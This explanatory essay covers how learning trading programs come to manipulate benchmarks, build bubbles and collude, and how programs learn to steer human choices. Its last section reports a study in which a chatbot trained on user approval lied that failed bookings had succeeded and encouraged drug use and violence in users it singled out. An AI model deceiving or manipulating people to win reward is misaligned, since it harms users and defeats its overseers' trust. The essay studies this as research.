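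The simulated market has one potential manipulator and many background traders. The benchmark is calculated from the prices of actual trades, which matters because orders alone can move it. In the best-known benchmark scandal, manipulating LIBOR took a false report, because that interest rate was based on what banks reported about their own borrowing costs.

The manipulator has holdings outside the market whose value depends on the benchmark, so its payoff is what it earns by trading plus what the benchmark adds to those holdings. In some runs it follows a simple fixed strategy, and in others it learns by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table of values.

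The background traders have no stake in the benchmark. They follow zero-intelligence strategies, which means they set prices partly at random, around what the asset is worth to them, and form no beliefs about what other traders are doing. The manipulator therefore can't profit by misleading them.

Manipulation paid anyway. The manipulator earned less from trading itself but gained significantly more on its outside holdings. The effect on everyone else depends on who is counted, which some invented figures make easier to see:

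| | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from trading, background traders | 950 | 960 |
| Gains from trading, manipulator | 50 | 20 |
| Manipulator's gain on outside holdings | 0 | 100 |
| Total for everyone in the market | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Loss to those on the other side of the holdings | 0 | −100 |
| Total for everyone affected | 1,000 | 980 |

Shearer and Rauterberg found the same pattern. The traders' combined gains from trading fell, but their total gains, including benchmark holdings, rose. If someone else holds the other side of the manipulator's contracts, that person pays for the manipulator's gain, and the market as a whole is worse off. Someone who looked only at the traders' total profits would conclude that manipulation had done some good.

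The result supports part of the argument for manipulation without understanding. The program learned to manipulate from reward alone, with no instruction to do so and no one to deceive. But this is a fairly easy case, because the reward includes the benchmark directly and the program doesn't have to discover a long chain of steps that is rewarded only at the end. If the program's score covered only its trades in the shares, it would include the loss but not the gain, and the program would learn to avoid those trades. Whether a real trading program has an incentive to manipulate could therefore depend on whether the firm scores each desk separately or scores the whole portfolio.

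### Starting a price run

In a 2010 paper asking for comments on the structure of US share trading, the SEC described momentum ignition as a series of orders and trades meant to "ignite a rapid price move either up or down". The trader takes a position early and closes it once others have moved the price further. The SEC said the first orders could provoke trading programs into buying or selling more aggressively, or trigger stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. It thought the strategy would do most harm in thinly traded shares, where a little volume can move the price a long way.

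Stop-loss orders make the arithmetic simple. Suppose a share trades at $20.00 and every 100 shares sold lower the price by a cent, while every 100 bought raise it by a cent. Owners of 3,000 shares have stop-loss orders at $19.90. A trader borrows 1,000 shares and sells them:

| Step | Price before | Price after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader sells 1,000 | 20.00 | 19.90 | 19.95 |
| Stop-loss orders sell 3,000 | 19.90 | 19.60 | 19.75 |
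| Trader buys back 1,000 | 19.60 | 19.70 | 19.65 |

The trader sold 1,000 shares at $19.95 and bought them back at $19.65, for a profit of $300. Without the stop-loss orders, the trader would have bought them back at $19.95 on average and made nothing. The entire profit comes from the followers, whose selling moved the price by 30 cents.

The owners of those 3,000 shares would otherwise have kept them, and they sold without changing their minds about the shares' value. Like the pension fund's managers in the earlier example, they had set up a rule that someone else's trade triggered.

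There are fewer documented cases than for spoofing, probably because the evidence consists of ordinary trades. Tse, Lin and Vincent (2012), analysts at Credit Suisse, searched European share data for a burst of volume at a steady price, followed by a sharp move and then a reversal. They estimated that this pattern appeared 1.6 times a day in the average large European share, with a typical move of 0.38% lasting about a minute and a half. Those figures are at best an upper limit, since a large order from an impatient investor could produce the same pattern.

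A Norwegian case is clearer, although it involved only one follower. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, noticed that Timber Hill's market-making program changed its prices by the same amount after a trade of any size. They bought small lots of thinly traded shares, which raised the program's price a step each time, and then sold it a large lot at the higher price. The program's price impact wasn't proportional to the size of the trade, so it left the kind of opening that Huberman and Stanzl's condition rules out. An Oslo court convicted the two men of market manipulation in 2010, and Norway's supreme court acquitted them in 2012.

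Larsen and Veiby needed a trader model, meaning a record of how one participant reacts, and that participant had no mind to model. A learning program could have found the same pattern by accident. Each purchase followed by a higher price would have raised the value the program assigned to buying a few more shares, and the final sale would have paid for all the purchases.

### Why followers make bubbles profitable

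Stop-loss orders run out, so a larger scheme needs positive-feedback, or trend-following, investors, who keep buying because the price has gone up. Some of them expect past gains to continue. Others have limited information and reasonably take a rising price as a sign that somebody may know more than they do, which is the logic of Kyle's model.

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, modeled how well-informed speculators trade alongside positive feedback investors. In the model, speculators who know an asset's value push its price further from that value, whereas economists had usually assumed that they push it closer.

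In the simplest version, the price starts at 0 and three rounds follow, so all prices are changes from the starting level. Good news worth v is coming.

1. Only the speculators know the news, and they can buy.
2. The news becomes public. Trend followers buy β shares for each dollar by which the price rose in round 1. Everyone else sells α shares for each dollar by which the price exceeds v.
3. The asset pays out v on average.

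In round 2, purchases have to equal sales, so β × p₁ = α × (p₂ − v), where p₁ and p₂ are the prices in the first two rounds. Rearranged, this is

p₂ = v + (β/α) × p₁

Speculators can work this out in advance. If p₂ is going to be higher than p₁, buying in round 1 is free money, so they buy until the two prices are equal. Setting p₁ = p₂ = p gives

p = v / (1 − β/α)

If the news is worth $5 and trend followers respond half as strongly as the others (β/α = 0.5), the price goes to $10. Without speculators, the price would stay at 0 in round 1, the trend followers would have nothing to follow, and the price in round 2 would be $5. The speculators' early buying brings in the trend followers, who pay $10 for something worth $5.

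The price rises much further when trend-following is stronger. It overshoots by 56 cents when β/α is 0.1, and reaches $25 when β/α is 0.8. At 1 or above, the formula no longer applies because nothing stops the rise.

These speculators may not be manipulating anyone. The model has many of them, each too small to affect the price, so each would buy whether or not its own order had any influence. Each anticipates the followers but doesn't cause them to follow on its own. That changes if a few speculators are large enough to move the price themselves.

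### Programs that plan a bubble

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, puts learning programs in that position. The research is joint work with Goldstein and Yan Ji. The market has three main groups:

- positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls
- arbitrageurs, who trade against prices that look wrong but can do so only up to a limit
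- a small number of informed speculators, large enough that their trades affect the price

In the experiments, programs trained by reinforcement learning take the place of the speculators. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

Their learning method differs from the one in the same team's earlier paper on collusion, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji). Goldstein calls the earlier method reactive Q-learning, because the program only responds to how its past actions turned out. The newer method, which he calls AI planning or coupled Q-learning, gives the program some structure for anticipating how events will develop, so it can consider how a trade now will change the situations it faces later.

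The difference is one of degree, since plain Q-learning can also learn the two-step spoof. But a bubble takes many more steps, and the early purchases lose money unless the later ones succeed. A program that can estimate the outcome of a sequence of trades doesn't have to complete the whole sequence by chance first.

The programs with planning learn to trade together on real news. When the asset's value rises, they buy and push the price above the new value. The trend followers buy because the price is rising, which pushes it higher. The programs then sell, and the price falls back to the asset's value. They profit both as the price rises and as it falls, at the expense of the trend followers. The scheme also works in reverse, when the programs drive the price too low and then buy the asset back. In slides for a talk, Goldstein (2026) describes the end of this process as a "crash-like reversal".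 Neither competitive trading nor reactive Q-learning produced this price path.

### Why the programs don't betray one another

Joint bubbles are harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Dou identifies two obstacles, one of which is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does once the bubble is large.

An invented example shows the problem. Two speculators each hold 100 shares of an asset worth $100, and they have pushed the price to $112. Selling 100 shares lowers the price by $8. If both wait one more round, trend followers will take the price to $114. If either sells now, the trend breaks and the followers stop buying. The average price each speculator gets is:

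| | Other waits | Other sells now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 106 | 100 |
| Sell now | 108 | 104 |

Each speculator does better by selling now, whatever the other does, but each gets $104 if both sell now and $106 if both wait. Speculators who foresee this have less reason to help build the bubble.

The other obstacle is weak punishment. Firms can usually sustain collusion because a firm that deviates loses future profits when the others retaliate. In this market, if a speculator holds back early on and no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it.

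The programs nevertheless arrive at rules that sustain the scheme. Dou calls them compounded price-trigger rules. In an ordinary price-trigger strategy, a program trades gently while the price stays within some range and aggressively once it leaves that range. If a rival departs from the scheme, its trades push the price out of the range, and the other programs' aggressive trading punishes it. Goldstein says the mechanism behind the bubbles is similar but more complicated. In both cases the trigger is a price, so a program doesn't need to identify which rival departed from the scheme, or to represent that any did.

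The result requires strong trend-following. Dou reports that the programs converge on destabilizing strategies when feedback trading is strong. The model of De Long and colleagues suggests a reason. When trend-following is weak, the price hardly overshoots, and a large speculator's own buying and selling costs more than the followers contribute. A related paper by Dou's team, summarized in the American Economic Association's *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026), is consistent with this. In its model, learning programs could either correct wrong prices, which steadies the market, or ride bubbles and get out in time, which destabilizes it. Which they did depended critically on the market they were in.

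### Whether planning is a model of other traders

A program can build a bubble and sell to the people who follow it without understanding them, though it looks as if it does. To plan this, it needs to forecast how the situation changes after each action, and the situation can consist of prices, the asset's value and the program's own holdings. That is a market model, the second of the four grades of understanding. The model includes the trend followers only as a tendency for the price to keep rising after a rise.

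One could test whether a program models other traders' minds by changing trend followers' beliefs without changing any price. For example, the exchange could announce that a recent rise had no news behind it. A program with a model of minds could predict that many trend followers would stop buying. A planning program that has learned only from prices would keep trying to push the price up, and would detect the change only when the followers failed to buy.

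Planning may make more difference to intent than to understanding. Ashton's definition of intent requires foresight, which is doubtful for a Q-learning table, but a program that plans a price path does have a forecast. Dou writes that the speculators coordinate without "shared intent", and Goldstein writes that they do so without explicit intention. They are right in the sense that the programs have not agreed on anything with each other. But each program could still foresee the bubble and benefit from it by itself, which is enough for intent under Ashton's definition.

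### The followers are simulated too

Goldstein argues that learning programs, unlike people, won't behave differently just because they are in an experiment. This is a good argument about the speculators, since the same program could trade in a simulation or a real market. It doesn't apply to the trend followers, because they stand in for real investors and the researchers decided how they behave. The experiment shows that programs can learn to exploit people who follow trends in this way, but it assumes that enough such people exist and that they keep trading this way.

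But investors who buy at the top of one bubble may be more careful in the next, and trading programs can learn the same caution. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train simulated traders, some in markets with bubbles and some in markets without. Traders with no experience of bubbles behaved like short-term trend followers and made bubbles worse. Traders that had experienced bubbles paid more attention to what the asset was worth and tended to dampen bubbles.

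In the same experiment, the inexperienced traders learned to follow trends without being programmed to, because doing so had been profitable in the markets they had seen. If many firms train their programs on calm periods, those programs could likewise end up following each other. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) mentions the broader concern that markets become fragile when many algorithms use similar strategies. In such a market, a planning program could start a price run that only other programs follow.

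## Algorithmic collusion without agreement

Algorithmic collusion means pricing or trading programs earning more than competition would allow, with or without an agreement between their owners. Programs that build a bubble together profit by pushing a price too far, but programs can also profit together by, for instance, quoting higher prices or placing smaller orders than competing traders would.

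That definition of collusion is based on the result. Lawyers usually define collusion by the means, and look for an agreement between competitors. Many economists look for a different means, a pattern of reward and punishment in which each firm keeps its price high as long as its rivals do, and cuts it when a rival charges less.

The definitions can conflict. Two hotels might charge too much because both underestimate how many guests a lower price would bring. Their profits would look like a cartel's, but the hotels would have no agreement and no way to punish each other. Learning programs can end up in the same position.

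### Posters and odd eighths

In the simplest cases, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. The software adds nothing new in these cases, because the crime is the agreement. David Topkins was an executive at a company that sold posters through Amazon Marketplace. According to the Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, he and his co-conspirators fixed the prices of certain posters from September 2013 to about January 2014. Mondaq's *First E-Commerce Price Fixing Prosecution Yields Swift Guilty Plea* recounts that Topkins allegedly wrote the code that set his company's prices at the agreed levels. He agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine.

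A case from Nasdaq is harder to classify. In the early 1990s, dealers there quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple, almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. If dealers use only even eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

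Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple shares on the next trading day.

*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, a reply to the original paper with almost the same title, instead attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favored dealer regardless of who has the best quote, so a dealer who offers a better price wins little extra business. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, also found that competition between dealers need not drive spreads down to cost, but showed that dealers could use the avoidance of odd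 eighths to coordinate. The speed of the change favors coordination, since dealers' costs and brokers' habits are unlikely to have changed overnight. The publicity led to investigations by the SEC and the Department of Justice, and Nasdaq adopted new rules on handling orders from January 1997, as Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) describe.

The dealers at least knew one another's habits and could have explained why a narrow quote was unwelcome. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had Q-learning programs, rather than people, repeatedly set prices for competing firms. According to the summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the programs learned without communicating to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any program that undercut the others. Most later research on algorithmic collusion builds on that experiment.

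### A market with two informed traders

Firms selling in shops can see their rivals' prices, but traders in a financial market see a price that combines everyone's orders, so it is less obvious that traders could collude. Dou and colleagues tested whether they could in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (NBER Working Paper 34054, July 2025). This is the earlier of the team's two projects and does not include the planning that produced bubbles in the other.

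Their market extends Kyle's model. In each period a new short-lived asset trades, such as an option about to expire. Its value averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. There are four kinds of participants:

- two speculators, who know the value and choose how much to order
- noise traders, who order at random
- information-insensitive investors, who sell when the price is above 1 and buy when it is below, whatever the news
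- a market maker, who sets the price so as to hold little inventory and stay close to the asset's value

In the main experiments, the information-insensitive investors trade 500 units for each change of 1 in the price, so the price impact of one unit, λ, is about 1/500, or 0.002.

The paper compares the speculators' behavior with two benchmarks. Under competition, each speculator does the best it can given what the other orders. In a perfect cartel, they choose orders that maximize their joint profit. With two speculators, the formulas are:

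competitive order = (value − 1) / 3λ

cartel order = (value − 1) / 4λ

If the value turns out to be 2, and noise traders happen to order nothing, the results are:

| | Orders | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 each | 1.67 | 55.6 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 125 each | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
| One breaks ranks | 187.5 and 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

Smaller orders leave the price further below the asset's value, so each unit earns more. But a speculator who places a larger order gains 7.8 immediately, at the other's expense. If both then compete for one period, each loses 6.9 compared with the cartel, or 6.6 after applying the paper's discount factor of 0.95, which is not quite enough to deter the larger order. If they compete for two periods, each loses 12.9 after discounting, which is enough.

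The other speculator, though, can respond to a breach only if it can detect the breach from the price. In the example, a breach moves the price by 0.125. When the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 0.1 units, they typically move the price by 0.0002, so the breach is obvious. When the standard deviation is 100 units, they typically move it by 0.2, which hides the breach. Dou and colleagues prove that collusion sustained by such responses is impossible when there is too much noise. It is also impossible when information-insensitive investors are scarce, because speculators must then trade so cautiously to protect their information that the price reveals little about their orders.

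### How restraint takes hold when noise is low

In the experiments, Q-learning programs replace the speculators. Each program's state consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, its Q-table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. A program has no data on the other's orders or profits, and the researchers did not instruct it to cooperate.

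With little noise, the programs arrive at collusion in stages:

1. While both programs explore a lot, large orders earn good profits against a rival that orders at random, so their entries rise.
2. As exploration fades, both programs place large orders most of the time. The price moves most of the way to the asset's value, profits fall, and so do the entries for large orders.
3. In states where the last price moved only moderately for the last asset's value, small orders end up with the highest entries. When both programs place small orders, the price again moves moderately, which brings back the same kind of state and raises those entries further.
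4. In states that follow a large price move, large orders still have the highest entries, so both programs place large orders.

The fourth step has the effect of a punishment, so the whole pattern is a price-trigger strategy, similar to the rules behind the bubbles but simpler.

Dou and colleagues tested the finished programs by adding unexpected noise orders. An extra order equal to 0.25% of a program's average order had no effect on later trading. After extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, even though neither had deviated from the collusive strategy. The effect was weaker in the period after that. Human colluders who followed a price trigger would respond in the same way, since they too could observe only the price.

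In a second test, the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. That program gained and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and lost. The researchers then retrained the programs without the last price as an input. The extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the response to prices had sustained it.

### The same profits from a learning error

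When there is a lot of noise, price triggers can't work, but the programs still earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning, in which a program stops making aggressive trades after bad luck and doesn't try them again often enough to correct the mistake.

In the same example, one program orders 125 units and noise moves the price up or down by 0.2. The other program would earn 37.5 or 87.5 by ordering 125 units, and about 33 or 108 by ordering 187.5. The larger order earns more on average, 70.3 compared with 62.5, but its results vary more.

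Suppose a run of bad luck pulls the entry for the larger order down to 60. The program switches to the smaller order, and only occasional exploration, which becomes rarer over time, can correct the entry. If good luck had pushed the entry up to 80 instead, the program would have kept placing the larger order, and ordinary results would have brought the entry back to about 70. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates. Large orders have the most variable results, so they are the most likely to be underestimated and abandoned.

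Each program makes a mistake that costs it money, given what the other does. But when both make this mistake, both place small orders, as members of a cartel would, and both make more money than if neither had made it.

The researchers repeated the forced deviation in this noisier market. The program that placed the larger order again gained at the other's expense, but this time neither program responded. Both went back to their usual orders in the next period, including the one that had gained.

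Two other results separate the price-trigger mechanism from over-pruning. Raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 increased collusion when noise was low, as one would expect if future punishment matters, but made almost no difference when noise was high. As noise increased, the extra profit fell as the price trigger weakened, then rose as over-pruning took over.

Both mechanisms need only the lowest grade of understanding, "reward only". The price trigger at least resembles a strategy, since small orders are profitable only because of how the other program would respond to a large price move. Over-pruning doesn't depend on any response. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it might not count as collusion in Calvano's terminology, but they include it because it does the same kind of damage. They also point out that if regulators limit what programs can remember, this might prevent price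 triggers but could make over-pruning worse.

### What it costs everyone else

With little noise, the programs captured about 75% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. A two-member cartel in this market earns only 12.5% more than two competitors do, so the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

The paper shows the effects on the market mainly in charts. Putting the 75% into its formulas for the low-noise market gives these approximate figures:

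| | Competition | Learning programs | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order when the value is 2 | 167 | 146 | 125 |
| Share of the news that reaches the price | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| Price informativeness (competition = 100) | 100 | 77 | 56 |
| Liquidity (competition = 100) | 100 | 70 | 50 |

Price informativeness here is the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise orders. Liquidity is higher when a noise order changes the market maker's inventory less. When profit is 10% higher, informativeness is about 23% lower and liquidity is about 30% lower.

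Each program earned about 54 per period on average. With little noise, almost all of this profit came from the information-insensitive investors, who lost about 108. By the same formulas, they would have lost about 98 to competing speculators, so most of their loss came from trading against better-informed parties, and collusion added the rest. With a noise level of 100, each program again earned about 54, while the information-insensitive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

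### Market makers that stop cutting prices too soon

The second mechanism doesn't depend on the details of that market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) found a similar error in programs that quote prices, using an experiment designed to rule out punishment.

Two Q-learning programs act as market makers, and each offers to sell one share to a client. She buys from the cheaper one if its price is below what the share is worth to her. The share pays 4 or 0 with equal probability, and clients are more likely to buy when it will pay 4. Each program chooses among 139 prices and learns from its own profit. Its only record of earlier prices and trades is the 139 entries in its table, so it can't respond to a rival's price cut with one of its own.

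The competitive price is 2.68, in line with Glosten and Milgrom's model. After a million clients, the programs charged 4.97 on average. Their final prices were above the competitive price in all 1,000 runs.

At a price of 5.00, each program earns an average of 0.30 per client. A program that cut its price to 4.90 would win every sale and earn an average of 0.59, but its profit from any one client would be 0, 0.90 or 4.90, with a standard deviation of 1.71. Random exploration tries each price about 90 times, so the measured average would have a typical error of 1.71 / √90 = 0.18. That is large compared with the 0.29 gain from cutting the price, and the rival's price keeps changing in the meantime.

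At high prices, the gain from undercutting is large enough to stand out from the noise, so the programs start by cutting prices. As prices fall, the gain shrinks relative to the noise and the programs explore less, so they stop cutting before prices reach the competitive level. This also explains why prices were closer to competitive with more market makers, since undercutting is then more rewarding, and further from competitive when clients' demand was more varied.

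Smaller price steps are a standard way to encourage competition, but they can have the opposite effect. Although they let a program undercut at less cost, they also give it more prices to test, so it tests each one less. *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022), a separate study of market-making programs, reports that small steps lower trading costs but slow learning.

Colliard and colleagues modeled the owner's choice of how long to let a program explore and found that owners have little reason to extend it. A program that explores more undercuts its rival and earns more for a while, but the rival's program then learns to cut its price too, and both earn less. The owners therefore benefit from a learning error they didn't plan, and competition between them doesn't remove it.

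### Petrol stations and a laboratory

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. They tracked how often each station changed its prices per day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

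Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To account for this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had, since headquarters may have subsidized the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, reports that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

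The pattern of margin increases suggests weaker competition. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted a pricing program, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Several other things could raise margins, such as better forecasts of demand, but a program that was just better at forecasting should also have helped stations with no competitor and stations that adopted alone.

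After all the stations in a market adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Part of this result comes from the method, because the study identified adopters partly by their fast responses. The difference between cuts and rises is more informative, and it resembles punishment for cutting prices. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the companies involved. The study also does not show whether neighboring stations used the same software, or whether the software learned to respond to cuts or had a rule for it.

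In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2023), participants set prices for firms in small markets, and in some markets a program ran one of the firms. The program followed a version of tit-for-tat, which copies what others did in the last round. In markets with three firms, prices were significantly higher when a program ran one of them. The program's firm earned less than its human rivals, and telling participants that a program might be present made no significant difference.

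This experiment is direct evidence that a program can change the prices people set without representing what they think. A fixed rule was enough, because people who raised their prices saw the program raise its price too. But the researchers chose that rule, so the experiment doesn't show that a learning program would discover it.

### Is this just how markets work?

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He counts 322 variants of it in the 44-page paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who in their abstract deny any "agreement, communication, or intent". In Brown's view, colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, so the word does not apply where there is no agreement.

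This is fair as a point about ordinary English. Dou and colleagues explicitly define collusion by behavior, not by the intent that legal definitions usually emphasize. Their definition requires that traders earn profits above the competitive level and that a trader could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. Calling the result "uncompetitive trading" instead would not change any of the paper's numbers.

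The claim in Brown's title is stronger, and partly right. Even competing speculators keep their orders small, as the insider in Kyle's model does. In the example, even under ordinary competition, the price does not reflect a third of the news. Small orders alone therefore don't show collusion. But the benchmark already accounts for that restraint, and the programs traded about an eighth less than the benchmark.

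### Slow learning and identical programs

A more practical objection is that Q-learning takes too long. The programs in the speculators' market needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods before their strategies stayed unchanged for a million periods in a row. At one period per second, that is between three and more than 8,000 years of trading, and no market stays the same for that long.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulators before using them. Simulation is fast enough for this, since a cluster of 400 processor cores finished 1,000 runs in about six hours. The reply is weaker for price triggers than for over-pruning, because a trigger depends on two programs learning together, and rival firms don't usually train their programs in the same simulator. With over-pruning, a single program could learn to trade cautiously in a simulator and continue to do so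 in the market.

Slow learning strengthens the concern about learning errors. The market makers charged too much because they stopped experimenting too early. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*, a summary by the researchers, says that learning to compete properly could take data from billions of trades, but real markets change too quickly to supply that much.

Researchers have begun to test newer methods, which learn faster than a table does. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links uncompetitive results to memory in programs that use neural networks to carry out large orders. This fits the finding that price triggers depend on knowing the last price. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) cites evidence of punishment from experiments on electricity markets by Seredyński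 and Tsaousoglou, who forced programs to deviate and found temporary punitive bidding in some market set-ups.

Most of these experiments also pair programs of the same design, and programs of different designs may compete harder. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a market-making program trained to beat another took much of the other's business and narrowed the average spread. This objection is strongest against over-pruning, because a trader who noticed that the others were too cautious could place larger orders and keep the gain, since they would not respond. In Colliard's market, a single competent rival could nearly double its profit by undercutting.

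Different programs can still make the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that markets can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but that programs trained on similar data may share their errors. Over-pruning makes every affected program more cautious. The German margins also rose only where all the stations in a small market had adopted pricing software, although the stations may have used different programs. Collusion by learning programs therefore looks most plausible in markets with a few similar programs and no strong outsider. It is unknown how many financial markets fit that description, and Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept.

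### Whether collusion is manipulation

Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* describes collusive trading as a form of market manipulation that AI can carry out unintentionally. Kyle and Viswanathan's test for manipulation requires both harm to the market and an intentional scheme. The programs meet the first requirement because they make prices less accurate and the market less liquid. They don't meet the second, since over-pruning doesn't involve an intentional scheme.

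A spoofer makes money because other traders take an order as a sign of supply or demand that doesn't exist. The colluding programs' orders are real and in the right direction, but smaller than they would be under competition. The market maker in the experiment uses the last 10,000 periods to keep re-estimating what orders reveal, so it learns to allow for their size. The investors who lose money get a worse price, but nobody has misled them, so this isn't manipulation on the account used for spoofing.

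Price triggers more closely resemble manipulation by pressure, because each program's restraint depends on how the other would respond to a large price move. But each program puts pressure on the other, whose owner profits from it, and not on the investors who lose money, so "collusion" describes the arrangement better. The bubbles in the previous section combine collusion and manipulation, because the programs cooperate with each other and also draw in trend followers.

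Over-pruning isn't manipulation on any of these accounts. The programs keep placing small orders because they misestimate their own profits, and they would do so even if nobody reacted. The second premise of the argument for manipulation without understanding, that training rewards a program for causing reactions, doesn't apply to them. Other investors still lose money because of the mistake, and a rule that covered only manipulation wouldn't address that loss.

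## What a model of people adds: human experiments and language-model traders

Most of the learning programs described so far exploited simulated traders whose reactions researchers had programmed. Experiments on people test whether a program can find exploitable reactions that nobody programmed. Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test what a program gains from knowing something about minds. Their training text describes what traders believe and how spoofing works, so they are the systems most likely to have a model of minds, the highest of the four grades of understanding. It is less clear whether they use that model when they trade.

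### Steering people in three simple tasks

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people's choices. They followed the same three stages for each task:

1. People did the task in its ordinary form, and a small neural network learned from the records to predict each person's next choice.
2. A second program, called the adversary, practiced on that network and learned by reinforcement learning how to push its choices toward a target.
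3. The adversary then faced new people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

The network stands in for people in the second stage because reinforcement learning needs far more practice than volunteers could provide.

In one task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and a smiling face appeared whenever a choice earned a cent. The adversary's goal was to make people prefer one particular square. Before each choice, it set which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 participants picked the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

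Simulations against the network show how the adversary did this. It put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose that square, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so most of the other square's rewards went unseen. Some people tended to switch back after trying the other square and getting no reward, and the adversary then placed a reward on the square they had just left.

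The second task required people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the participant. It put more of the rare symbols near the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes. The 139 participants who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

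The third task is the closest to a market, because the program was the counterparty. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some of it to the program. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the program chose how much to send back. When rewarded for its own earnings, the program learned to repay generously at first, cut repayments sharply later and return nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a program that repaid at random. Another version, rewarded for equal earnings, left a smaller gap between the two players, so the same method can make outcomes fairer.

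### A record of behavior, not of beliefs

The network that imitated people predicted the probability of each possible next choice from their past choices, the rewards that followed and what was on the screen. Its training data contained nothing about what anyone thought. In the records of the third task, people invested more after a high repayment, so the adversary could learn to win people's trust without any representation of trust. The adversary had a trader model, the third of the four grades.

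A trader model can be very small. Dezfouli and colleagues considered networks with three to ten internal units. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues settled on four units in all 25 rounds of testing against human choices. They report that in the task with two squares, the adversary significantly shifted only the part of the network that describes how people respond to getting no reward.

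The model has to fit the player it is used against. The network that imitated people chose the target square 76.4% of the time against the adversary trained on it, but only 58.1% of the time against an adversary trained on Q-learning programs, a loss of about two-thirds of the effect. Likewise, Q-learning programs chose the target 73.4% of the time against the adversary trained on them and 55.2% against the one trained on the network.

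These experiments are the most direct evidence here that a program can learn to change what people do without representing their beliefs. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a market. The participants were playing for cents, and in the first two tasks the program also controlled the rewards or the display. A trading program controls only its own orders, and people who lose money to it can stop trading or change their habits.

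### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot has better information about its targets because they describe themselves to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn approval ratings from users. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost all test conversations.

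After a few rounds of training, when a user asked for a booking and the system returned an error, the model often replied that the booking had succeeded or talked the user out of the trip. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for doing so. In one version, only 2% of users would do this. The model learned to recognize them from hints in their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

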